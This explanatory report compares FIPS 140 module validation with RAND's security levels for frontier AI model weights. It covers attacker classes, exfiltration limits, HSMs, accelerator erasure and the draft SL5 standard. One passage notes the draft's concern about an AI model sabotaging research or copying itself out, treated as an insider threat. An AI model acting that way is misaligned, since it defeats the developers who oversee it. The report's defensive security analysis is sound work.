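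Some researchers have a different complaint, that FIPS 140 makes it harder to use better software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, usually with a computer checking the proof. Web browsers and operating systems already use some cryptographic code verified this way. *Modernizing FIPS for safe languages and verified libraries* (Protzenko and Spitters, 2024) argues that several requirements designed for hardware bring little benefit in software and discourage vendors from adopting verified code.

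The main criticism is of the integrity test, in which a module calculates a fingerprint of its own code and compares it with a stored value. An attacker who can replace the library can usually replace the stored value too. Modern operating systems can check a library's signature before loading it, but this check doesn't count toward validation because it happens outside the cryptographic boundary.

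The test is particularly awkward in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors. Rust programs normally combine a library and the rest of the program into one file, and a library cannot directly access its own machine code. To perform the test, a developer has to use C or switch off some of Rust's protections.

Protzenko and Spitters also object to running algorithm tests every time a program starts. They cite an internal Microsoft analysis that found the tests delay startup by up to 60 milliseconds. A person opening one program would not notice, but a script that starts 10,000 small programs one after another could take ten minutes longer.

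Manual code review is another obstacle. Verification tools often generate code that looks unusual, and the outcome of a review may depend on which laboratory the vendor chooses. The authors suggest that reviewers focus on the specification, which is shorter than the code, and on the proof that the code follows it. They also propose new assurance levels based on how much of a library its developers have verified.

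They do not want to abolish the program. They call the tests that compare an algorithm's output with known answers "incredibly useful." They also value the government's power to require minimum standards, and the laboratories' work on many combinations of processors and operating systems.

FIPS 140-3 already addresses part of the complaint about delays by letting a module postpone most algorithm tests until a program first uses the algorithm, though the integrity test must still run at startup. The requirements also don't entirely prevent the validation of better software. The Go Cryptographic Module uses a memory-safe language, and BoringCrypto, a validated module from Google, contains code from Fiat-Crypto, one of the verification projects that Protzenko and Spitters praise. The evidence better supports their claim that the rules add cost and awkward code than their stronger claim that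 FIPS prevents the adoption of better software.

Formal verification would also leave some of the same gaps. Developers could prove that a library implements Dual_EC_DRBG correctly, and the algorithm would still be suspect. ROCA's weak primes would satisfy a specification that required only prime numbers of the right length. Verification is best at removing programming errors, such as those in U-Boot, and would be most useful alongside independent review of the algorithms and specifications.

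### What a Level 3 certificate supports

In the table's example, a buyer is considering an HSM with an Active FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 3 overall and has already checked the certificate's caveats and the ratings for individual areas.

| The buyer can conclude that | The buyer cannot conclude that |
|---|---|
| An accredited laboratory tested a named version, and the CMVP accepted its report | The HSM delivered to the buyer is unaltered, runs that version and stays in approved mode |
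| The approved algorithms gave correct answers in the tests | The algorithms have no undiscovered or hidden weakness |
| The HSM uses an approved random number generator | Every key it generates is hard to guess |
| The enclosure or coating met the Level 3 tests, and opening any cover or door erases unprotected keys | The HSM would withstand drilling, a well-equipped laboratory or a set number of hours of attack |
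| The HSM checks each operator's identity | Every request from a logged-in operator or computer is legitimate |
| Secret keys enter and leave either encrypted or in separate components over a trusted channel | The people carrying the components will not collude, or keys generated elsewhere are strong |
| The HSM met the Level 3 requirements in every area that counted toward the overall rating | An attacker cannot learn keys from its power use or electromagnetic radiation |
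| The components inside the cryptographic boundary met the applicable requirements | The login program, server and other components outside the boundary are secure |
| The CMVP has not revoked the certificate or made it Historical | The HSM has no serious flaw, known or unknown |

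## How security levels for model weights are defined

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each is meant to stop, whereas FIPS 140 specifies mechanisms. The levels cover only the theft or copying of a leading AI model's weights. They do not cover a customer who misuses the model through its normal service, or an intruder who secretly alters it.

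RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes, listed ways of stealing weights and asked the experts which classes could use each one. It then chose defenses for each security level. The report notes that standards for one narrow kind of system, such as FIPS 140-3, can be more concrete than general security frameworks. It places its own levels closer to these narrow standards.

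### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers |
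| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and wiretaps |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

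The classes describe operations rather than groups. A skilled criminal gang that attacks many companies at random runs an OC2 operation, but it may reach OC3 when it concentrates on one target. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer therefore has to consider both what a state can do and how much the state wants the weights.

The budgets understate the resources states can use in an attack. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a year, which might barely cover salaries. But the state has already paid for its tools, its stock of unpublished software flaws and its access to telephone networks, so one more attack costs much less than it would if the state were starting from nothing.

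OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and employees who want to steal the weights. An employee usually has less money and skill than a syndicate, but may already have permission to use the systems that hold the weights. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, and the SL3 benchmark includes the measures needed against both.

### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector is a method that helps an attacker get closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 vectors in nine categories, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and scores how likely a single operation in each class is to succeed using each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The table shows seven of the vectors.

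| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting digital access to an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks, such as measuring radiation from a device | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
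| Breaking through physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For OC1, 28 of the 38 vectors have the lowest score. For OC5, none have the lowest score and 20 have the highest. The scores generally apply to an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. When a vector is aimed at a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, its score applies to a target that has that defense.

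Of the attack vectors, breaking through hardware security is the closest to the physical attacks in FIPS 140. Even an OC5 operation has only about a 50 percent chance of succeeding this way, compared with more than 80 percent for bribery. A developer that bought excellent hardware but did little to protect against bribery of its staff would therefore remain exposed to the easier attack.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they disagreed most about states and about side-channel attacks and other methods outside ordinary computer security. RAND warns that the scores may be too low because many state operations never become public.

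RAND first assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it addresses, then adjusted the lists on the experts' advice. For example, the score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, and SL3 is the first level with a program against insider threats. Side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, and SL4 is the first level that requires shielding the weights from simple side-channel eavesdropping.

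A weakness of this rule is that a score of 1 can still mean considerable risk. If a method works 15 percent of the time and ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 percent. That success might be only one step toward stealing the weights, but a developer facing many attackers shouldn't treat a score of 1 as zero.

### What each level means

Each level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number, and its benchmark includes the measures from all the levels below.

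| Level | What the system should probably stop | Main additions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Prompt software updates, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | The same basics applied everywhere, and testing by an outside company |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
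| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Extreme isolation of the weights, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails. The number of layers rises because states may know of many unpublished software flaws, each of which could defeat a layer.

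The assurance is weaker at the highest level. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

The measures are preliminary benchmarks that estimate the minimum a system would need, and implementing them does not by itself establish the level. RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." A developer could implement every measure for SL3 but overlook a flaw in the program researchers use to access the weights. A criminal who finds the flaw may be able to steal the weights, so the system has not reached SL3. Another developer might stop the same attackers with different measures and reach SL3 without completing the list.

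The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better read as informed proposals than as settled engineering requirements.

### Encryption, physical security and hardware

The full benchmarks contain dozens of measures. The table follows the three areas closest to FIPS 140.

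| Level | Encryption and keys | Physical security | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks | Mostly standard cloud data centers with guards | Recent devices that can block malicious code at startup |
| SL2 | At least 256-bit encryption in storage, with keys in a management system | Guarded data centers and a log of visitors | Hardware security keys for staff logins |
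| SL3 | Weights and keys on dedicated machines | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Suppliers with a good security record |
| SL4 | Keys generated and kept inside a protected part of the processor | No phones or laptops nearby; neither one person nor two can enter without further approval | Audited hardware, simple dedicated devices for every outside connection |
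| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key | Several armed guards, nobody alone with the system, frequent inspections for drill holes and replaced cables | Mathematical proof that critical components work correctly, and possibly HSM-like devices for the weights |

At SL2, the change from 128-bit to 256-bit encryption is probably less important than the key management system, since 128-bit keys are already too long to guess. The key management system addresses a more likely problem, a key left in a readable file. RAND's example of the hardware security keys for staff is the YubiKey, which protects logins rather than the weights themselves.

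SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for government contractors, "or equivalent." SP 800-171 requires FIPS-validated cryptography to keep controlled government information confidential, so SL3 involves FIPS 140 only indirectly and sets no minimum FIPS 140 Level. SL3 does not mention FIPS 140 itself, HSMs or tamper protection.

SL4 introduces confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the computer's operating system cannot read, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE must generate and keep the key to the weights, run only approved code and output only the model's answers. RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, which amounts to tamper protection, but does not mention HSMs or a FIPS 140 Level. SL4 again includes FIPS 140 indirectly, through controls equivalent to FedRAMP High,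 the strictest set of requirements for US government cloud services.

Confidential computing on AI chips was immature in 2024, and chips then on sale did not protect against physical attacks. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues noted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial designs still excluded physical attacks from the threats they address.

SL5 is the only level whose description mentions both HSMs and FIPS 140. At SL5, a developer can keep the weights on a completely isolated network or inside a new kind of HSM built for AI. Unlike an ordinary HSM, this proposed device would store the weights themselves, run the model and allow limited further training. It would have no function for releasing the weights. RAND expected developers to need many of these devices to serve customers, and knew of none that existed.

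RAND says the proposed enclosure must meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6," but the standard's highest level is 4. RAND may have meant Level 4, but the text doesn't make that clear. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for advice. The reference shows that RAND wanted very strong tamper protection, but a manufacturer could not use it as a specification.

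### Limiting how fast weights can leave

The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (TB, 1,000 gigabytes) or more, so a developer can slow a theft by restricting how much data leaves. RAND introduces this restriction at SL3 and tightens it at SL4.

At SL3, a server holding the weights might let researchers run any code they like but send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model. Another suggestion is to allow each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, so that one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to remove 1 TB.

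The monthly allowance looks less safe if attackers control many accounts. With RAND's example of 50 accounts, they could copy out the whole terabyte in 20 months. They might not need all of it, because a model often still works reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the rounded copy is 250 GB, and they could copy it out in five months. RAND recommends a large safety margin for this reason, and a developer using the monthly allowance would need one.

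SL4 limits how much data can leave through each network connection and enforces the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables, so an attacker who took over the software could not raise it. The suggested limit for all connections combined is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model that is 50 GB a year, so even a copy reduced to 250 GB by rounding the weights would take five years to steal.

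SL5's isolated network has a separate cap of 50 GB a month on all data that leaves, including data on disks and paper. That is 600 GB a year, which is more than half of a 1 TB model but only 5 percent of a 12 TB one. For smaller models, the cap alone would offer little protection, and the developer would depend on the rule that several people review each removal.

Some experts considered output limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously hinder legitimate work. How much the limits hinder work probably depends on the kind of research, since researchers who study a model's internal workings may need to extract a lot of data.

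### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. The task force updated it on June 4, and the updated standard, still numbered 0.1, had 43 controls in ten groups.

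The draft uses RAND's OC5 attacker, which has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. In addition to the weights, it covers the model's inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. Developers must keep these assets secret, available and safe from tampering. The draft is intended mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, whose models might be worth more for that research than for serving customers.

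Thiergart and colleagues also consider an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, and treat it as a kind of insider. Many defenses against spies would also help against such a model, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for this threat.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls for US government systems. An overlay lists only what an organization must add or change. This saves work for companies that already follow the catalog, but its 43 controls are only part of SL5. Version 0.1 focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. A company that implemented all 43 controls would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

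The main design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include offices and several data centers, joined by encrypted links. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which contain the systems that need direct access to the weights, for example to train or run the model. Only code that the company has tested, signed and specifically permitted may run in the enclaves. Research experiments carried out by an AI model run in confined areas of the outer network.

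Each enclave must be in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. The limit should prevent theft of the weights even if other defenses fail. Data too large to send under the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is a problem for companies that train one model across several data centers, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with one delivery of physical media a day, but call the idea speculative. They also leave open whether well-encrypted long-distance links could be secure enough to replace the deliveries.

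The draft sorts staff by access into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Staff at the lowest level undergo basic background checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, the company interviews them and their references and verifies the answers. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must work in pairs. The scheme imitates government security clearances as far as a private company can. It may not be enough against OC5, and Thiergart and colleagues list possible government involvement as an open question.

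The draft also requires tamper protection for AI chips and FIPS 140-3 validation for some network equipment, but the company's own security chief or site manager would approve its buildings.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 data centers that run finished models. One of its main components is the data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The design is for a new kind of building, so it does not show that anyone has reached SL5.

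### Levels for algorithmic insights

A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how to train an equally good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduces a parallel scale for protecting this knowledge, ISL1 to ISL5. It uses the same five attacker classes and lists 44 attack vectors. Six of these are new, including spying on someone's screen and drawing out secrets in conversation.

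An important training method may fit into a few sentences, so an output limit that would delay a theft of weights for years would do almost nothing to protect it. To protect such methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, giving each person only the information they need. A developer can choose different levels for the two assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. A claim that a company has "SL4 security" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which asset it covers.

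### How developers and governments use the levels

Large AI developers publish policies that require stronger security as their models become more dangerous. RAND designed SL1 to SL5 to fit these policies. The policies often name the attackers to stop, but in 2024 they did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. Developers use the scale to different degrees in their policies and revise them often, so the details below apply to the 2025 editions.

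Google DeepMind used RAND's levels most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These levels were targets and did not describe the company's security at the time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A company could meet ASL-3 without reaching RAND's SL3, because SL3 covers insiders, while Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security had to stop.

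OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used the categories High and Critical, instead of RAND's numbered levels, for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asked them to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. That is close to OC3, although each company sets its own security goal.

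Security staff from these companies have also helped with the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgments list Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed does not imply agreement with the whole document, and it does not commit the companies to follow it.

The level each developer has reached is harder to determine. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart explained RAND's levels and then gave a personal estimate, apparently of where developers stood, because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere." The Task Force aims for SL5 in 2028 at the earliest, so on its timetable no developer could credibly claim that level before then.

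RAND includes outside checks in its benchmarks. From SL2, an accredited company must review the system and try to break in. At SL3, the testers must be an elite team with access to the design, the code and an employee's login. At SL4, they also need experience dealing with foreign intelligence services. But RAND sets no pass mark, issues no certificates and does not require developers to publish the results, so without a published outside assessment, a developer's claim to have reached a level is its own judgment.

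The US government has begun to work on more formal requirements. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft written for NIST and published in July, analyzes threats and gaps in security and makes basic recommendations. The draft responds to a call for new standards in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

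The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop lists talks on the SL5 overlay and on a "RAND SL3 Standard." The second title suggests that RAND, which said in 2024 that its levels were not meant to be used as a standard, is now working on one for SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 research, proposes a national effort to speed up progress toward SL5, the top level.

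## How the two scales compare when applied to weights

A developer can't convert a FIPS 140 Level into an SL, because a Level grades a device or program that holds keys, while an SL grades everything that protects the weights, including the developer's staff and buildings.

| | Level 1 to Level 4 | SL1 to SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the grade | One version of a cryptographic module | All the systems, people and buildings with access to the weights |
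| What defines a grade | Mechanisms that a laboratory can test | The strongest class of attacker the system should probably stop |
| What the scale protects | Keys, passwords and other SSPs | The weights of a leading AI model |
| Insiders | Operator logins and, from Level 3, split knowledge for plaintext keys | From SL3, screening, monitoring and approval by several people |
| Networks | Only the module's own connections | The developer's networks and every route by which the weights could leave |
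| Suppliers | The vendor's own development and delivery | The developer's suppliers, with stricter rules at higher levels |
| Weak points | The lowest area rating sets the overall Level | One workable route to the weights means the system has not reached the level |
| Evidence | A laboratory's tests and a public certificate | Outside testing and the developer's own judgment, with no certificate |

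Both scales deal with insiders, but FIPS 140 covers only what the module can enforce. At SL3, RAND also suggests limits on how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. A FIPS 140 laboratory has no reason to check these limits, because they depend on the customer rather than the module.

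The two scales differ in a similar way on suppliers. FIPS 140 examines how the vendor develops and delivers the module. RAND's scale, from SL3 up, requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to have security as good as the developer's own. RAND gives examples of why the rule is so broad. In one, thieves got into the network of Target, a US retailer, through the heating and cooling system and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers.

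A new attack also affects the two grades differently. Suppose a foreign state learns how to read keys from a particular HSM. The HSM keeps its Level until the CMVP acts, because the mechanisms that the laboratory tested are still there. A developer that relied on the HSM to stop that state loses its SL immediately, even if nobody outside the state knows about the attack. An SL is therefore closer to what a developer wants to know, but much harder to verify.

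### Why Level 4 is not SL4 or SL5

The shared number in Level 4 and SL4 is a coincidence. Suppose a developer keeps the key to its weights in a Level 4 HSM but lets every researcher's laptop use the HSM to decrypt the weights. A criminal who takes over one laptop can get the weights without breaching the HSM. The developer's overall security might not even reach SL2, despite the Level 4 HSM.

RAND's SL4 benchmark sets no minimum FIPS 140 level, so a developer could in principle reach SL4 with a module rated below Level 4 if guards, isolation and other layers stopped attackers first.

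The scales overlap most on physical attacks, but their level numbers don't match there either. NIST's guidance for testing a Level 4 envelope assumed an attacker without the resources of a major university or government agency, while SL4 and SL5 concern attackers who have such resources. RAND considers breaking into an HSM difficult but within the reach of skilled state actors, who can drill, dissolve, freeze or probe the device, or feed it abnormal clock signals. It estimates the chance of success at 20 to 40 percent for an OC4 operation and 40 to 60 percent for OC5.

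Those estimates are for protective hardware in general, and a Level 4 device should do better than average. How much better is unknown, because no FIPS 140 test measures resistance to that kind of attacker.

Even a perfect module would leave the other routes open. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of breaking the hardware and an 80 percent chance of bribing an employee, and either would be enough to get the weights. If the two chances are independent, the state has a 90 percent chance of success. Better hardware that cuts the first chance to 5 percent lowers the overall chance only to 81 percent. The developer would gain far more by making bribery harder.

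### Where weight security already uses FIPS 140

FIPS 140 still matters for weights because developers encrypt them and have to store the keys. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a security guide for organizations that run AI systems, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), but it doesn't specify a FIPS 140 Level.

The draft SL5 standard specifies a FIPS 140 Level for the links between a developer's sites. Thiergart and colleagues require network encryptors at the edge of each site that encrypt all traffic to the other sites. The cryptographic modules in these devices must have a FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or higher. FedRAMP already requires validated cryptography, but the draft deliberately sets a higher Level.

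Each link needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result, so an attacker has to defeat both. If each product had a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 percent.

The real benefit is probably smaller, because different brands can share a component. The ROCA flaw reached products from many companies through one Infineon library. A buyer should therefore check whether the two encryptors share chips or cryptographic libraries, as well as whether their brands differ.

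These encryptors would carry mostly research code, prompts and model outputs, because whole models have to travel between weight enclaves on encrypted physical media. The draft sets no minimum Level for the module that encrypts those media. It relies on existing government frameworks, which call for FIPS-validated cryptography where components support it. A Level 1 module might therefore qualify to encrypt whole models, the task where a stolen key would do the most damage.

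Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that Level 3 is enough even for the encryptors. The alternative is Type 1 equipment, which is certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) and available to government bodies and their contractors. In their draft, they call Type 1 a higher standard and say it may be preferable if the government cooperates, but they list the choice as an open question.

There are good reasons to doubt that Level 3 is enough on its own. NIST wrote FIPS 140 for unclassified information, whereas SL5 is meant to stop the most important operations of foreign intelligence services. The case for Level 3 depends more on using two encryptors. The draft takes that idea from the NSA's "Rule of Two," part of a program that protects classified information with commercial products. This gives the approach some official backing, but the draft leaves open whether several encryptors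 in series could secure a long-distance link against a state at all.

The draft also borrows from key management by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group. One suggested way to enforce this is split knowledge.

### A short key and a large model

A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, while the weights of a leading model may occupy a terabyte (TB) or more. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, about 31 billion times the size of the key. The table shows how long each would take to send out over a low-bandwidth connection.

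| Speed of the connection | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 0.26 milliseconds | 93 days |
| 50 GB per year, RAND's suggested SL4 limit for this model | 0.02 seconds | 20 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour, an example from SL3 | 0.3 seconds | 285 years |
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |

Bandwidth limits can therefore protect weights but not keys. For a 256-bit key to take a year to steal, a developer would have to limit the connection to one bit every 34 hours, which is too slow for any other use.

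The limits protect weights only while the model is much larger than the data that must leave for legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep that data small, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. RAND also warns that thieves may not need the full terabyte, because some models consist of many specialized parts and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. A tenfold reduction would shorten a theft that takes 93 days to about nine days, and one that takes 20 years to two.

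A key is much smaller than the weights it protects, which makes it a better target for some attacks. RAND makes this point about side channels, such as power use and radiation, through which a working device leaks information. Many experts consider it infeasible to steal a whole model this way because the leak is so slow, but it may be fast enough to steal the key that decrypts the model or a credential that gives access to it.

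A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted weights. An attacker might copy them from a poorly guarded backup or steal a disk in transit between two sites. Once the attacker has them, the bandwidth limit no longer matters, and the attacker needs only the 32-byte key. HSMs are most valuable in this case, because the key is small enough for one device to hold and the device never has to release it.

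Inside an enclave that strictly limits outgoing data, stealing the weights takes years even if other defenses fail. Outside the enclave, anyone who gets an encrypted copy and its key has the whole model immediately. A developer should therefore budget to protect the keys for backups and transported disks at least as well as those for the main system.

### Answers that reveal something about the weights

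An HSM can sign millions of messages without revealing its key, because cryptographers design signature methods to keep the key secret. AI developers don't design models to keep their weights secret in this way, and each answer carries some information about the weights. RAND cites researchers who recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether an attacker could extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

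An attacker can also use a model's answers to train a new model that behaves like the original. This may give the attacker much of what makes the weights valuable without the weights themselves. A sealed device that runs the model and never releases the weights would not protect against this.

RAND's proposed HSM for AI would therefore need restrictions that an ordinary HSM doesn't. It would allow some further training, but its hardware would limit the choice of loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors. Someone who could choose any formula might design one whose results reveal the weights. The restrictions would have to hold for all the requests the device receives in its lifetime. RAND leaves other questions open, such as how devices would share weights during training and how a developer could quickly copy a model to more devices when demand rises.

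### Erasing a model

Tamper response suits keys because a module can erase a 32-byte key almost instantly. It can also protect a terabyte of stored weights. If the disk holds the weights only in encrypted form, erasing every copy of the key makes them unreadable, even if a thief already has the disk.

RAND's SL5 benchmark makes key erasure a stronger protection by ruling out any method of recovering a lost key. But it also makes false alarms more damaging. If a faulty sensor erases the only copy of the key, the developer permanently loses that copy of the model. The developer would then need another copy of the weights, encrypted under a different key, and would have to protect that copy just as well.

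Weights in use are harder to erase. AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, usually hold the weights in memory in plaintext while the model runs. Erasing the key to the stored copy does not erase these plaintext weights, so the accelerator must also overwrite its memory.

The speed of overwriting memory is probably not the main problem. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 GB of memory with a published bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. At that rate, it could overwrite all of its memory in about 24 milliseconds. An attacker copying the same data over a 100-gigabit-per-second network connection would need more than six seconds. Newer accelerators have more memory but also more bandwidth, so their overwrite times are of the same order of magnitude.

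It is harder to ensure that the chip can still do the overwriting during an attack, which requires power, functioning memory circuits and software that the attacker hasn't changed. A modest store of energy inside the enclosure could supply the power, since running an H100 for 24 milliseconds at its maximum of 700 watts uses about 17 joules. Keeping the chip's control circuits working would be more difficult.

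If an attacker cuts the power to an accelerator, its memory loses its contents on its own, but not immediately. RAND lists the cold boot attack, in which an attacker freezes memory chips with liquid nitrogen to preserve data after a shutdown.

One accelerator chip also holds only part of a large model. A 1 TB model needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB each, so a thief who reads one chip gets at most 8 percent of the weights. If a quarter of the weights were enough, as RAND fears may be true of some models, the thief would need four chips. An alarm in one chip should therefore make the others erase their memory too, or the thief can learn from the first failure and try again on the next.

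FIPS 140 would probably not require an accelerator to erase model weights. Its zeroization rules cover sensitive security parameters (SSPs), which are values that the module needs for its own security. Weights are more like the documents that a module encrypts for its owner. A laboratory could therefore run every zeroization test on an accelerator without having a reason to check that the weights were erased.

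Erasing one copy of the weights also leaves the others intact. A developer that serves many customers runs the same model on many groups of accelerators, and may have backups, old versions from training and copies that researchers forgot to delete. RAND treats less secure copies as a separate attack vector because a thief will choose the one that is easiest to steal.

Some designs would make erasure impossible. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas with one model's weights built permanently into the silicon. The chips produce about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of a GPU. But a module can't erase weights that are part of its wiring, and a thief who steals a working set of chips may be able to run the model without extracting anything. The developer would have to rely on physical security,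 or on a lock that stops the chips from running without permission.

Encrypting the accelerator's memory could make erasure much easier. *Tessera* (2026) proposes this for small devices, such as those in cars, where the accelerator shares its memory with the main processor. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory, and the accelerator decrypts each piece inside the chip just before using it. If an alarm went off, the device would then need to erase only the key and the small amount of data in use.

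The proposal responds to a real weakness. *Tessera* reports recovering all the weights of three small models from an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for robots and vehicles, by reading its memory through an ordinary system file. The test required control of the operating system but no software flaw. Decrypting weights as they are used would be harder in a data center, where an accelerator like the H100 would have to decrypt up to 3.35 TB every second to avoid slowing the model down.

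### What current accelerators leave out

The draft SL5 standard requires tamper protection for accelerators in weight enclaves wherever confidential data is in plaintext, including the compute cores and memory as well as the part that stores keys. Chip manufacturers must also guard against tampering during design and production, because a hidden change to the chip could bypass every other defense.

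The draft doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. The developer chooses the mechanisms based on its own risk assessment, and zeroization is only one possible response. Before accepting a delivery, the developer must test a sample of the accelerators. The draft's example tests, none of which involves a physical attack, check that memory is isolated, that the chip can prove its identity and that it blocks unsigned firmware.

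A FIPS 140 Level could fill part of this gap, but a laboratory would first have to decide how to classify an accelerator. Accelerators usually combine processor and memory chips in one package, which could be treated as a single chip or as a multiple-chip module. The choice matters because, under the 2001 rules, a single chip can reach Level 4 without a detection envelope. Testing under either classification wouldn't cover resistance to the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

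The confidential computing that manufacturers currently offer doesn't fill the gap either. Thiergart and colleagues, citing Nvidia documents from 2023 and 2025, note that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The chips may still have physical defenses, but manufacturers don't promise protection if someone opens the server and attaches a probe.

Software protection also has gaps. In Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that processor's protection may also be able to reach the accelerator. The SL5 draft calls for the accelerator to protect itself even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. It mentions Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does this, so the idea seems technically possible.

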